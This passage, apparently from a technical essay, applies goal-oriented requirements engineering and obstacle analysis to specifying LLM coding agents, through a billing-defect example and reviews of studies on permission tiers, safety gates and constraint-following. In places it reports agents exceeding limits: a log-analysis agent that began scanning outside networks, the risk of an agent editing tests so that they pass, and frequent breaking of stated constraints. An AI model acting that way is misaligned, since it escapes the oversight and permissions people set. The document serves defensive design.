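Are these three obstacles all there is? Suppose that none of them occurs. While the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are then out and unblocked, and it is not aquaplaning. It does not follow that the wheels are turning, because D1 to D3 only state what turning wheels require. They don't state what is enough to make wheels turn. With D1 to D3 alone, the set is incomplete. Now add one more property:

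- D4: MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning ⇒ WheelsTurning

With D4 in Dom, the assumption follows and the same three obstacles are domain-complete. But the analyst has only written down another belief about aeroplanes. If that belief is wrong because there is a fourth cause that nobody thought of, the proof of completeness is still valid, but the wheels can fail to turn even when none of the three obstacles occurs.

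Van Lamsweerde and Letier also give a procedure for finding missing obstacles. The analyst describes the case in which the goal fails and none of the listed obstacles occurs, then asks whether that case is possible. For the runway, D4 excludes it. Applying the procedure to A1 leads to the edited test files, which a later section discusses. *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, by Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, automates much of the search. As van Lamsweerde describes it, a model checker, which is a program that explores the possible behaviours of a formal model, produces one behaviour in which the goal fails and one in which it holds. A learning program then proposes conditions that explain the difference, the analyst selects one, and the search repeats with that obstacle excluded until no failures are left. In his example, the goal is to mobilise an ambulance crew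 by phone. The first obstacle found is that the crew does not respond, and the second is that the ambulance is not ready. The method guarantees a complete set of obstacles, but only relative to the domain properties in the model.

The remaining case for R1 is that the server is up, the password works, the agent has enough time and information, and the tests still don't pass. To exclude it, the engineer would need a property like D4 for the agent, stating that it always succeeds under these conditions. No such property is true of a language model. The set of obstacles to R1 is therefore incomplete unless she adds one for the agent failing when none of the other obstacles occurs.

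An engineer need not know why an obstacle occurs in order to respond to it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier made this point about the device that reports where ambulances are. They did not know its internals, so they stopped their analysis at the obstacle that the device gives a wrong location. Similarly, an engineer can plan for an agent that has no working version by five o'clock without knowing whether it misread the code or kept repeating the same steps.

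### Choosing a response

Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a response to an obstacle a resolution and divide resolutions into three groups: eliminating the obstacle, reducing how often it occurs, and tolerating it. In the table, prevention, substitution and weakening are ways of eliminating the obstacle, and restoration and mitigation are ways of tolerating it.

| Response | Change to the goal model | In the billing task |
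|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Add a goal that the obstacle never occurs | Missing credential: the engineer checks the agent's database login before it starts |
| Goal substitution | Choose another refinement of the parent goal | Server down: a colleague recalculates the affected invoices by hand, without the tests |
| Agent substitution | Give the goal to another party | Expected behaviour unknown: a colleague who knows the contracts works out the right totals |
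| Weakening | Add a condition so that the goal no longer covers the obstacle | Server down: R1 applies only if the server stays up |
| Reduction | Make the obstacle less probable | Deadline too short: the agent runs only the failing tests while it works, and the full set once at the end |
| Restoration | Add a goal that the target holds soon after the obstacle occurs | Server down: the agent reruns the tests as soon as the server is back |
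| Mitigation | Add a goal that limits the consequences | Deadline too short: the billing team holds tonight's invoices until somebody has fixed the defect |

The analyst can also change the domain itself. Ambulance crews in London received printed orders that included the incident's location, so a crew could take a vehicle other than the one the system had allocated and still find its way. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest leaving the location off the printed order and showing it only on the terminal in the allocated ambulance. They warn that this would be quite risky if the terminals are likely to break down. For minor obstacles, the analyst can decide to do nothing.

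Weakening is one of the most frequently used responses, according to van Lamsweerde, and it is also the easiest to misuse. Once R1 applies only if the server stays up, an outage no longer violates it, but R1 and A1 no longer entail G. The engineer then has to weaken G as well, or add a goal that requires whoever runs the server to keep it up on release days.

Mitigation can be weak or strong. Weak mitigation achieves a reduced version of the obstructed goal. If a participant cannot come to a meeting, for example, the scheduler can at least make sure that they send an excuse. Strong mitigation achieves the parent goal even though the subgoal has failed. If too much water flows into a mine for the pumps to handle, an alarm and an evacuation still ensure that nobody drowns. Holding the invoices is strong mitigation because no customer gets a wrong invoice even if the agent misses its deadline.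 It also works for a dead server, a missing password and an unknown rule. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest favouring the response that resolves the most obstacles at a similar cost, so holding the invoices is probably the one to start with here.

A response must also still work when the obstacle it addresses occurs. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde make this a formal condition in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, requiring that the obstacle not obstruct the new goal. Suppose the engineer tells the agent to warn her whenever a test fails. If the server is down, no test runs, so no test fails and she gets no warning. She can avoid this by telling the agent to warn her at five o'clock unless it has had a run in which every test passed.

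Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also require that the new goal help achieve a higher-level goal or a weakened version of it. They offer a proof that a response meeting both conditions makes the higher-level goal more probable. The inequality in the proof shows only that the probability cannot fall, though it rises if the response ever works when the obstacle occurs. More importantly, the proof compares the original higher-level goal with a version that may be weaker, so some of the improvement can come from weakening the goal.

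New goals can also conflict with existing ones. Giving the agent the engineer's own database password would be the quickest way to supply the missing credential, but the password may let the agent change data, and R2 forbids it to change anything outside the repository. A read-only account resolves the obstacle without this conflict. The engineer should also look for obstacles to each new goal. For example, the colleague who knows the contracts may be on holiday. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend repeating the analysis until the remaining obstacles are acceptable. They also advise against settling on responses too early, since an obstacle that looks minor may obstruct other goals too.

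### Deciding which obstacles matter

The 2000 paper left it to risk analysis to determine which response to choose, and the Louvain group later added a way to calculate which obstacles matter most. Experts estimate the probability of the most specific obstacles, and the analyst combines these estimates up through the model to the top goal.

Van Lamsweerde works through this with illustrative figures for an ambulance service that must reach 95% of incidents within 14 minutes. He supposes that 20% of ambulances are in an unfamiliar area, that satellite navigation fails in 10% of those, and that a crew with both problems gets lost 95% of the time, so 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9% of ambulances get lost. After adding traffic jams and breakdowns, he finds that about 4.3% of mobilised ambulances arrive late. Together with similar estimates for the other leaf goals, this gives the service a success rate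 of 92.8%, which is 2.2 points too low. No single obstacle would bring the rate below 95%, so an analyst who assessed each one separately might accept them all, but some pairs of obstacles would. Getting lost and getting stuck in traffic together leave the rate 1.8 points short, so he would resolve that pair first.

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 again assumes independence, but the obstacles in the billing task can easily share a cause, such as a network fault that takes down both the test server and the database login. The estimates are also uncertain. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, distinguishes physical uncertainty, such as the chance that a sensor breaks, from knowledge uncertainty, which is how far off the expert's estimate of that chance may be. Changing the system reduces physical uncertainty, and collecting more data reduces knowledge uncertainty. A company that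 has used a coding agent for a month has little data about it, and a new version of the model may make some of that data obsolete.

### The London Ambulance Service check

The main test on a real system of the techniques published in 2000 is van Lamsweerde and Letier's analysis of the London Ambulance Service. Its computerised dispatch system failed twice, in October and November 1992, and a public inquiry documented what had gone wrong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed a goal model of the system, starting from the goal that every incident gets resolved. They used regression, patterns and the checklist to derive obstacles to each leaf goal, then compared those obstacles with the events of 1992.

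The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many that had not. For example, regression and patterns led to the obstacle that an ambulance other than the allocated one takes the order, and many of the reported failures came from handling this badly. Other obstacles matched crews not pressing the buttons that report their status, or pressing them in the wrong order, and messages lost in radio blackspots. The analysis also suggested sending ambulances only to incidents in their own division, to reduce how often crews get lost in unfamiliar areas. The older system had this rule, the failed system dropped it, and its successor restored it.

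This is weaker evidence than it looks, because van Lamsweerde and Letier already knew about the failures when they did the analysis. They took the goal model from the inquiry report, which also described the failures they wanted to find. The report's influence is visible in places. For example, they list "established work practice" among the reasons a crew might take the wrong ambulance, which an analyst would learn from the inquiry and could hardly derive from the goal.

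Van Lamsweerde and Letier's summary lists about three dozen obstacles for two parts of the goal model, and eight of them match events from 1992. A long enough list will cover most things that happen. To prevent the failures, the developers would have had to recognise which obstacles were important, and van Lamsweerde and Letier left estimates of likelihood and severity outside the scope of the paper. They claim only that handling these obstacles early would have forced the developers to raise the right issues, which would "hopefully" have made such events impossible.

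In a fairer test, one team would derive and rank obstacles before a system goes into use, and another would record what then goes wrong. This would be easier for a coding agent than for an ambulance system, because a company can run the same agent on hundreds of old defects in a week and compare its failures with the obstacles listed beforehand.

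## Turning a goal model into instructions, permissions and checks

The billing engineer now has a goal model with requirements, assumptions, obstacles and responses to the obstacles. To use it, she has to divide its parts among the prompt, the tool permissions, the program that runs the agent's loop and the success check. Where she puts each part determines whether software enforces it or she can only ask the agent to respect it.

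### Where each part goes

The agent's requirements go into the prompt because they describe work the language model has to do. The engineer writes R1 in plain English and includes its parent goal, correct invoices, so that the agent can use it to judge a repair that passes the tests but looks wrong for other invoices. Nothing forces the agent to follow these instructions.

Avoid goals can often move from the prompt to software that enforces them. R2 forbids changes outside the repository, and an operating system can detect and block such a change when the agent attempts it. KAOS calls this agent substitution, because the operating system replaces the language-model agent as the party responsible for R2. The operating system cannot take over R1, because it can monitor which files a program writes to but not whether a change to the rounding code is correct. R1 is also an Achieve goal, and blocking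 actions cannot fix a defect. For R1, such software can at most stop the agent at the deadline and alert somebody.

The engineer also has to choose the level at which software enforces a rule. Checking each command against a list of permitted ones is not enough to enforce R2 if the list includes running the tests, because the agent can edit the tests first. A test can contain any code, including code that deletes other teams' files on the test server. It is safer to run both the shell and the tests in containers, isolated environments in which they can change only the repository.

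Assumptions in the goal model become checks. Before the agent starts, a script can try the database login, and a colleague who knows the contracts can check part of A1 by comparing the expected totals in the failing tests with what those customers owe. Some assumptions can become false during the task, so they need to be checked when the agent relies on them. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called informed abstention, which wraps a program around each tool. Before a call goes through, the program checks that the agent has the necessary information, has verified the relevant facts and has permission. A request to pay a bonus, for example, must name the employee, the amount and the justification. If something is missing, the agent asks for it, runs a limited check or hands over to a person. The method's developers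 tested it in simulated personnel and software-operations tasks, using preconditions they had written themselves, so the tests evaluated how the method enforces preconditions, not whether those preconditions were the right ones.

Responses to obstacles become conditions for stopping or escalating. The program that runs the agent can enforce conditions based on time, cost or number of attempts. An instruction to ask the engineer if the billing rule is missing has to go into the prompt, because the agent must judge whether the rule is missing. The agent may wrongly believe that it has found the rule, so the engineer also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

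The root goal is the test of success. If the engineer accepts the work because the tests pass, she is testing R1 and relying on A1 for the rest. She learns more if somebody other than the agent recalculates a few invoices, because that tests G itself. Domain properties hold whatever the agent does, so they need no enforcement, but it may help the agent to know some of them, such as that a complete test run takes 40 minutes.

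### The billing task on one page

The colleague needs an hour to recalculate invoices before the release at six, so R1's deadline moves to five o'clock. The agent's seven hours and the colleague's one hour add up to the eight in G.

| Part of the goal model | Statement | Where it goes | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root goal G | The billing code computes the totals that customers owe | Success test | The colleague recalculates ten affected invoices from the contracts |
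| Requirement R1 | Find out why the totals are wrong, correct the code and get every billing test to pass by five | Prompt | Nobody |
| Reduction of the deadline obstacle | Run only the failing tests while working, and the full set once at the end | Prompt | Nobody |
| Response to an unknown billing rule | Ask the engineer if the repository does not contain the rule | Prompt | Nobody |
| Avoid goal R2 | Change nothing outside the repository, apart from comments in the issue tracker | Tool permissions | The containers, a read-only database account and a tracker account that can only comment |
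| Assumption about the login | The database accepts the agent's password | Check before the start | A script that starts the agent only after a successful login |
| Assumption A1 | The tests pass only if the code computes the right totals | Check before the start | The colleague compares the expected totals in the failing tests with the contracts |
| Assumption about the test server | The server stays up until five | Check during the task | A script that alerts the engineer to an outage |
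| Response to a missed deadline | Stop at five and hand over, unless a full test run has passed | Stop condition | The program that runs the agent |
| Mitigation | Hold tonight's invoices if the deadline passes or a recalculated total is wrong | Written procedure | The billing team |
| Maintain goal | The accepted correction stays in the code until the release | Repository settings | The repository server, which rejects later changes to the billing code |
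| Assumption about the release team | The release contains the accepted version | Check at the release | A script that compares version numbers |

In three of the twelve lines, the engineer relies entirely on the agent's cooperation. The recalculation will probably catch a wrong repair or a misunderstood rule if either error affects any of the ten invoices. The stop condition limits the damage if the agent wastes time on full test runs.

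Enforcement also makes the agent less flexible. If the defect is in the shared rounding library, an agent with R2 in its prompt could ask the library's owner and then make the change. In a container, it can't make the change until the engineer extends its access.

The agent can still edit the test files, because a good repair often includes a new test. The colleague checks the expected totals before the agent starts, so this check doesn't cover later edits. A later section discusses this gap.

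### Authority tiers and stop conditions

Some actions, such as merging a patch, are acceptable once a person has reviewed them. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose an Agentic Delegation Policy, a document that sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent carries out autonomous actions without review. It may propose advisory actions but needs a person's approval to carry them out, and it may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions. In their example of a code review agent, reading a proposed change is autonomous, posting a comment on it is advisory and merging it is prohibited.

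The policy also covers the agent's purpose, its memory, its coordination with people and other agents, the evidence that it works, and what happens when it changes. The part on purpose must include explicit stop conditions, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a level of uncertainty. Arora and colleagues treat "keep trying" as a requirements decision that teams often leave out, which leads to runaway agents. Their other example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, has to stop if data is still missing from a patient's chart after two hours. The part on change requires a team to retest the tier boundaries and escalation conditions, as well as accuracy, when it upgrades the language model. This retesting rule would be a useful addition to the billing page if the company uses the agent for more than one night.

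Arora and colleagues also claim that KAOS and i\* lack constructs for tiered permissions, approvals and handoffs. KAOS has no special symbol for a tier, but its Avoid pattern can express all three. C ⇒ ¬T prohibits an action T, and C ⇒ ¬T W N makes it advisory if N stands for a person's approval. An autonomous action needs no formula. For merging, the advisory version is

AgentWorking ⇒ ¬Merge W Approved

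Writing it this way draws attention to the meaning of Approved, which must refer to this patch in its present form. If Approved only means that the engineer has approved something today, her first approval permits every later merge. A hospital manager can read the policy, unlike the formulas, and is less likely to forget about memory or stop conditions when using it.

Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and worked through the two examples on paper, without building or testing an agent. They intend teams to spread the policy across prompts, tool definitions, monitors and policy engines (programs that allow or block individual actions), but leave it to future research to work out how to translate the policy into working controls. They also want teams to justify using an agent at all before writing a policy. Their own code review agent fails this test, because a language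 model in a fixed workflow would be enough.

### Rules for combinations of tool calls

The tiers mostly classify one action at a time, but actions that are harmless separately can do harm together. The billing agent is allowed to read sample invoices from the database and write comments in the issue tracker, so it could copy a customer's name and debts into a bug report that the whole company can read. R2 does not rule this out because it exempts comments.

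*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts of a system. The analyst lists the people the agent affects and what they value, then turns each value into a possible loss. The analyst then works out which behaviour could cause each loss and writes requirements to prevent the losses serious enough to address. In the paper's example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's medical appointment, then mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. To prevent this loss of privacy, one rule forbids emails from containing data that should be kept private from their recipients. Because attendees also value hearing about changes, a second rule requires the agent to email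 every attendee after each calendar update.

Turning a value into a loss is much like negating a goal in obstacle analysis. But Doshi and colleagues' procedure has no counterpart to regression or domain-completeness, so the analyst has no formal way to tell whether the list of harmful behaviours is complete. The procedure has the advantage of starting with everyone affected, including people who have no part in the task. An engineer who only refines G would probably not think of the privacy of the customers whose invoices the billing agent reads.

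Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four lists: combinations of calls and data flows that software always blocks, those it requires, those it permits without asking, and those that need the user's confirmation. A program outside the agent would check every tool call against the lists. This check requires information about which data is private and what each tool can do, so Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. With these labels, the billing engineer could add a line to her page saying that the agent's comments need her confirmation once it has read from the database.

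The shell is harder to label because the same tool can list files or upload them to a stranger's server. With a single label for "can execute commands", the engineer must choose between blocking the shell, requiring confirmation for every command, and cutting off its network access in some other way. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents built for one narrow task because they consider general-purpose agents too broad for precise safety requirements.

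They tested the rules on a formal model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analysis tool checks every behaviour of a model up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the tool quickly found behaviours that leaked private data. With them it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. This shows that the rules prevent leaks in the model, up to that length, if the labels are right. They were still planning the program that would intercept a real agent's calls.

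Rules like these don't work if some tool calls bypass them. In the source code of an open-source agent framework, Yu found three different implementations of the check that a file lies inside the agent's workspace, so a developer could fix a flaw in one and leave it in the others. Yu proposes writing each rule once, as an aspect, a piece of code that the compiler attaches to every function the rule concerns. He offers 12 patterns for security, reliability, cost and record-keeping, each linking a goal model to an aspect. One checks the remaining budget before every call to the language model, which would enforce a stop condition on cost. In a trial on rate limits, he replaced about 195 lines of code, spread over eight tool functions, with eight one-line annotations. The trial is evidence only that the patterns make the code tidier, though a single check is also easier to get right.

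### A specification that compiles into a prompt

Software can enforce little of some goals because they concern the content of the agent's answers. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, give an example from a bank, where a manager asked an agent why a region had reached only 80% of its target and it replied with a list of further figures. In their method, domain experts write a specification in five layers: the questions the agent should cover, the causes it should trace, the data for each question, when it may interpret or recommend, and what it must not do. The causes form a chain of four dimensions, from results back through the staff's activities and resources to the wider market. The specification is compiled into a system prompt, which was about 200 lines long in their pilot at a commercial bank.

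Yu and Zhao tested their prompt on 20 questions that they wrote themselves. The average number of boundary violations fell from 2.1 with a general prompt to 0.1 with theirs, and the average number of dimensions covered rose from 1.2 to 3.8 out of four. Much of the difference may be because the general prompt did not contain the specification. One person did all the counting, and they claim no statistical significance. The prohibitions are only text in the prompt, so nothing enforces them.

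KAOS does not assume that agents behave consistently. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998), in *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*, expected people, devices and software to violate requirements and assumptions from time to time, as the ambulance crews in their 2000 paper do. Yu and Zhao are therefore wrong to include KAOS when they justify their new method by claiming that older goal-oriented methods assume consistent behavior.

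The remaining part of the claim concerns the software itself. When a conventional program violates its requirement, a programmer can find and correct the faulty code. A language-model agent can satisfy its requirement in one run and violate it in the next, with no faulty line to correct, so the analyst has to work with measured success rates, as Alrajeh and colleagues did in the police project.

Yu and Zhao also claim that the older methods model obstacles as exceptions, whereas language-model agents need prohibitions as primary constraints. This confuses obstacles with prohibitions, which are goals. KAOS gives Avoid goals the same standing as Achieve goals, and van Lamsweerde's train example starts from an Avoid goal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde do call obstacles "exceptional conditions", but they mean departures from an ideal course of events and consider dealing with them crucial. Some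 obstacles also can't become prohibitions on the agent, although 4D-ARE's translation of obstacles into prohibitions suggests they can. For example, telling the billing agent that the test server must not go down achieves nothing.

Yu and Zhao still have a point about how many prohibitions an agent needs. Nobody has to forbid a conventional reporting program from giving career advice, because it prints only what it was programmed to print. In the bank pilot, agents without explicit prohibitions suggested reassigning staff who performed badly. A goal model for a language-model agent therefore needs many Avoid goals that would be pointless for conventional software. KAOS also offers no method for turning a requirement into wording that a language model will follow.

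### How teams write agent requirements

For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. From the interviews they developed a theory called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD). In this theory, a team typically scopes a vague need, builds a first agent, evaluates its behaviour and discovers unwritten requirements, which it uses in the next round. The system prompt often serves as the requirements document, in place of a separate specification. Over several rounds the requirements become evaluation criteria, such as a set of edge cases that the agent must pass, and the client usually decides whether the results are good enough.

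One interviewee's log-analysis agent took its role as an analyst too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside network addresses. He proposed a drastic rewrite of its system prompt. Under the mapping above, the failure revealed a missing Avoid goal, and his fix would have put that goal in the prompt, which can't enforce it. Blocking the agent's outgoing connections would have stopped the scans regardless of the prompt.

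Cannavale and colleagues conclude that a team cannot write a fixed specification that anticipates what it will learn from running an agent. Their interviews are good evidence that teams revise specifications as their agents run, but weaker evidence that they have to. An analyst could have thought to forbid scans of other people's networks before the agent ran, though this is easy to say in hindsight. One interviewee with a small, well-defined project said that a simple specification written at the start had been nearly right. The study relies on practitioners' accounts of their work, and Cannavale and colleagues did not examine any prompts or test suites. They recruited some participants through their own contacts. They expect their theory to fit less well in heavily regulated industries, where more of the specification has to be written in advance.

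Little research addresses this part of the work. Of the 355 papers on building agents in the survey by Ge and colleagues, 26 address requirements and 215 address testing. In those 26, Ge and colleagues found detailed mechanisms for enforcing requirements already supplied, but much less on how to arrive at them. They describe Doshi and colleagues' use of STPA as an explicit way to derive requirements, but say its evaluation is only preliminary.

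The survey also covers studies of the instructions developers write. Wen (2026) searched 878 cybersecurity skill files, which hold instructions for a particular kind of task, and found signs of a worked example in only 19%. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described maintaining instruction files in their repositories, adjusting lists of prohibited actions and struggling to decide how explicitly to state goals and constraints. Galster and colleagues (2026) looked for such configuration files in 2,926 repositories, but a file's presence does not show that anyone uses it.

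The lines of the billing page that will still apply after tonight's defect is fixed, such as R2 and A1, would also fit well in a repository file. Cannavale and colleagues recommend that teams keep successive versions of their prompts, review them with the people concerned and trace each requirement into them. The engineer would have to do the same for the container settings and the scripts, because most of her page is not in the prompt.

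## Whether agents behave better under a more detailed specification

The billing engineer's specification has grown from one sentence to twelve lines. Obstacle analysis usually lengthens a specification because most responses to an obstacle add a goal. The extra lines help only if the agent follows them or software enforces them, and if they don't interfere with the repair.

A direct test would give one agent the same tasks under two prompts of equal length, one derived from a goal model and the other written as ordinary instructions. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison, and Cannavale and colleagues found no earlier empirical study of the requirements process for generative-AI agents. Yu and Zhao's bank trial isn't a direct test because its two prompts differed in content. A company with a record of old defects could run the direct test itself, but it would need roughly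 350 runs per prompt to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one at the usual statistical standards.

### A gate built on two obstacles

Almohammadi and colleagues come closest to testing obstacle analysis itself, because they build their risk gate on a KAOS model. Their main example is an assistant that looks after an elderly person. The root goal has three subgoals: monitor the resident's state, preserve the resident's trust, and complete the task, such as getting the resident to take medication. The model's two obstacles are that a sensor can fail without any sign and that the resident's trust can run out.

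The gate responds to both obstacles with the risk score introduced earlier, which does not depend on the sensor:

score = min(1, P × S / T)

- P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of recent prompts from the assistant, so repeated prompting counts more and more;
- S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A, where L is the resident's response time divided by the expected time, R is the rate of refusals and A is the rate of abandoned interactions;
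- T is the remaining trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks by up to 5% after each action.

Suppose a resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected five, R is 0.2 and A is 0.1. S is then 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, the score is 0.27 and the assistant carries on. After five, with trust at 0.6, the score is 0.56, just under the standard threshold of 0.6. Above that threshold, the assistant has to interrupt its task or switch to a fail-safe mode. When the score is below 0.6, an observation that fits none of the outcomes in the goal model still triggers milder responses, such as notifying a caregiver. The critical threshold for calling a person is 0.8 in part of the simulation.

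Almohammadi and colleagues simulated the gate with 100 random seeds and 100 time steps per seed. At each step, the simulated user resisted with probability 0.7, and a surprising observation occurred with probability 0.2. When the sensor froze, 96% of runs failed silently under a baseline that reacted only to surprise, compared with none under the full gate. The gate first intervened after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 for the baseline.

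The simulation's design favours the gate. A frozen sensor reports no surprises, so the baseline has almost nothing to react to, while the resistance that raises the gate's score occurs at most steps. Almost any rule that counted resistance would have intervened early. The simulation also uses the gate's own threshold to decide whether an escalation is a false alarm, so the reported absence of false alarms does not show that the escalations were needed. The result depends on the threshold too, since more than 20% of runs ended in silent failure when it was 0.8 or above.

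The other test used recorded answers from AgentHarm, a benchmark that embeds harmful requests in tasks for agents with tools. The gain of almost seven percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 amounts to 14 of the 208 scenarios. GPT-OSS-120B's refusal rate rose from 95.5% to 100%. Of the five models that hardly changed, one had a lower refusal rate, which should be impossible for a gate that can only add refusals to a recorded run.

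Almohammadi and colleagues themselves chose the severity weights that replaced L in this test, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. If refusals and abandoned interactions add nothing, the formula reaches 0.6 at the second tool call for cybercrime and at about the seventh for copyright. In that case, the gate limits the number of tool calls. It also gets the category from the benchmark, which a deployed gate could not do. All the scenarios were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how much legitimate work such a limit would stop. No agents ran live, so none had to continue after the gate intervened. Almohammadi and colleagues call their results initial feasibility evidence.

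### How often agents break the constraints they have

A longer specification achieves little if the agent ignores parts of it. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 200 tool-use tasks with explicit constraints, averaging seven types per task. The constraints included a maximum number of tool calls, a required order of tool use, and requirements for the length and content of the final answer. A program checked every step and explained each violation to the model, which could then try again.

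Every model violated constraints in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks without any violation, at 18%. If corrected violations are allowed, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most, at 34.5%. It corrected about 65% of its violations after feedback, compared with 19% for OpenAI's o3.

The models most often broke limits on resources, such as the number of tool calls, and requirements on the final answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing a task eventually, by trial and error, so they overlook limits on attempts. The prompt for the billing page includes a limit of this kind, telling the agent to run only the failing tests while it works. On this evidence, the engineer should expect the agent to break it fairly often. A program that counted full test runs and refused a second one before, say, four o'clock would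 be more reliable.

CCTU doesn't include a version of the tasks without constraints, so it doesn't show whether the constraints made the agents worse at the work itself. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do better.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as required and forbidden words. With ten rules, between 59% and 94% of essays satisfied all of them. This fell to between 9% and 31% with 40 rules, and to at most 2% with 80. The layout of the rules made no consistent difference.

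More rules mean more chances to fail, but that explains only part of this decline. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 94% of essays with ten rules, which corresponds to a reliability of about 99.4% per rule if failures are independent. At that reliability, about 77% of its essays with 40 rules should have satisfied every rule, but only 24% did. The model seems to follow each rule less reliably as more rules are added.

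*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews many similar measurements. In one, AgentIF, the instructions came from real agent applications, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. Models did worst on tool descriptions and constraints with a complex structure. Many responses to obstacles probably have such a structure, since they apply only if something happens. In SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations, accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last.

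Models seem to follow prohibitions more reliably than requirements for the end of an answer. In a 2026 study by Mittal, also summarised by Kutomanov, models had to follow formatting instructions while solving other problems. Compliance with prohibitions hardly changed, but compliance with requirements for the end of an answer fell by up to 50%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. If this carries over to coding agents, an Avoid goal in a long prompt is more likely to be followed than an instruction such as "run the full set once at the end".

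The engineer's prompt has only three lines plus a few house rules, far fewer than 40 rules, but adding detail can cause other problems. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models performed worse when one prompt included all of a task's requirements. Models often satisfied requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and a model update was more likely to break this behaviour than when the prompt stated the requirement. The engineer can therefore leave out some of what the agent already does, but she then has to check it again after every update.

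### What context files do for coding agents

Many repositories contain a context file of standing instructions for coding agents, and the reusable lines of the billing page would go there. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. With the developers' files, the agents' success rate rose by 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. Files written by a language model lowered it slightly, also within the range of chance. Both kinds of file made the agents more expensive to run, the model-written ones by more than 20%.

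The agents followed the instructions in the files and so tested and explored more, but this didn't help. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found that context files made no measurable difference to correctness across 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, and could rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Khatri's explanation is that the agents failed because they designed a feature badly or connected its parts wrongly, not because they lacked facts about the repository that a file could have supplied.

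This is fairly strong evidence that general background doesn't make an agent better at repairing code, but much weaker evidence about goal models. Both studies score a patch by running tests, which for the billing task would measure R1. A line such as R2 could stop an agent from damaging another team's server without changing that score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend context files for requirements the agent could not otherwise know, such as unusual conventions, and an assumption like A1 fits that description.

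### Showing, directing and enforcing

A specification can be given to an agent as a description, as an instruction at the right moment, or as a block on forbidden actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared these three forms on the same tasks. In each episode, a user led an agent through a purchasing project over 44 turns, asked for steps out of order, cancelled one midway and brought up finished steps again. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step it should have and no others.

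| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 38% |
| A checklist that was always correct | 55% |
| An instruction at each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

These figures are for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the first figure to 80% and left the last almost unchanged at 95%, so the gate helps stronger models less. One episode shows the checklist's weakness, as the agent wrote that a step was already marked as done and then ordered it again in the same reply.

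The experiment also tested the effect of adding one condition to a specification. The original project brief omitted the requirement that the agent perform each step only once. An analyst looking for obstacles might well have noticed the omission by asking what happens when a user mentions a finished step. On the same 32 episodes, adding a sentence with this requirement raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's successes from 16 to 32 when it reasoned step by step, and from 4 to 11 when it did not. A missing condition can therefore matter a great deal, but adding it helps a weaker agent less.

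The gate relies on a record of which steps are done and an interpretation of which step the user is asking for, and both can be wrong. The accuracy goal in the nuclear plant example is the same, except that the gate is a program instead of a human operator. When Zhang and colleagues added errors to the record, the gate's success rate fell from 98% to 72% with just under one error per episode, and to 41% with about two. In a separate test, they had another model reword the users' requests, and the gate misinterpreted about 2% of them. Its success rate fell from 100% to 78%, while the success rate of the instructions without a gate fell from 92% to 58%. The conversation and the checklist did no worse than before.

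Results on two outside benchmarks support the same conclusion. On airline customer service, a gate built from the airline's written policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when to act, a gate that enforced its own interpretation of the text lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were right.

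This supports using a container to enforce R2, since that requires no interpretation. A gate that judged whether a patch repairs the defect would be more like the gate on PM-Bench, so the engineer would do better to treat its verdict as advice.

### When the constraints leave no honest answer

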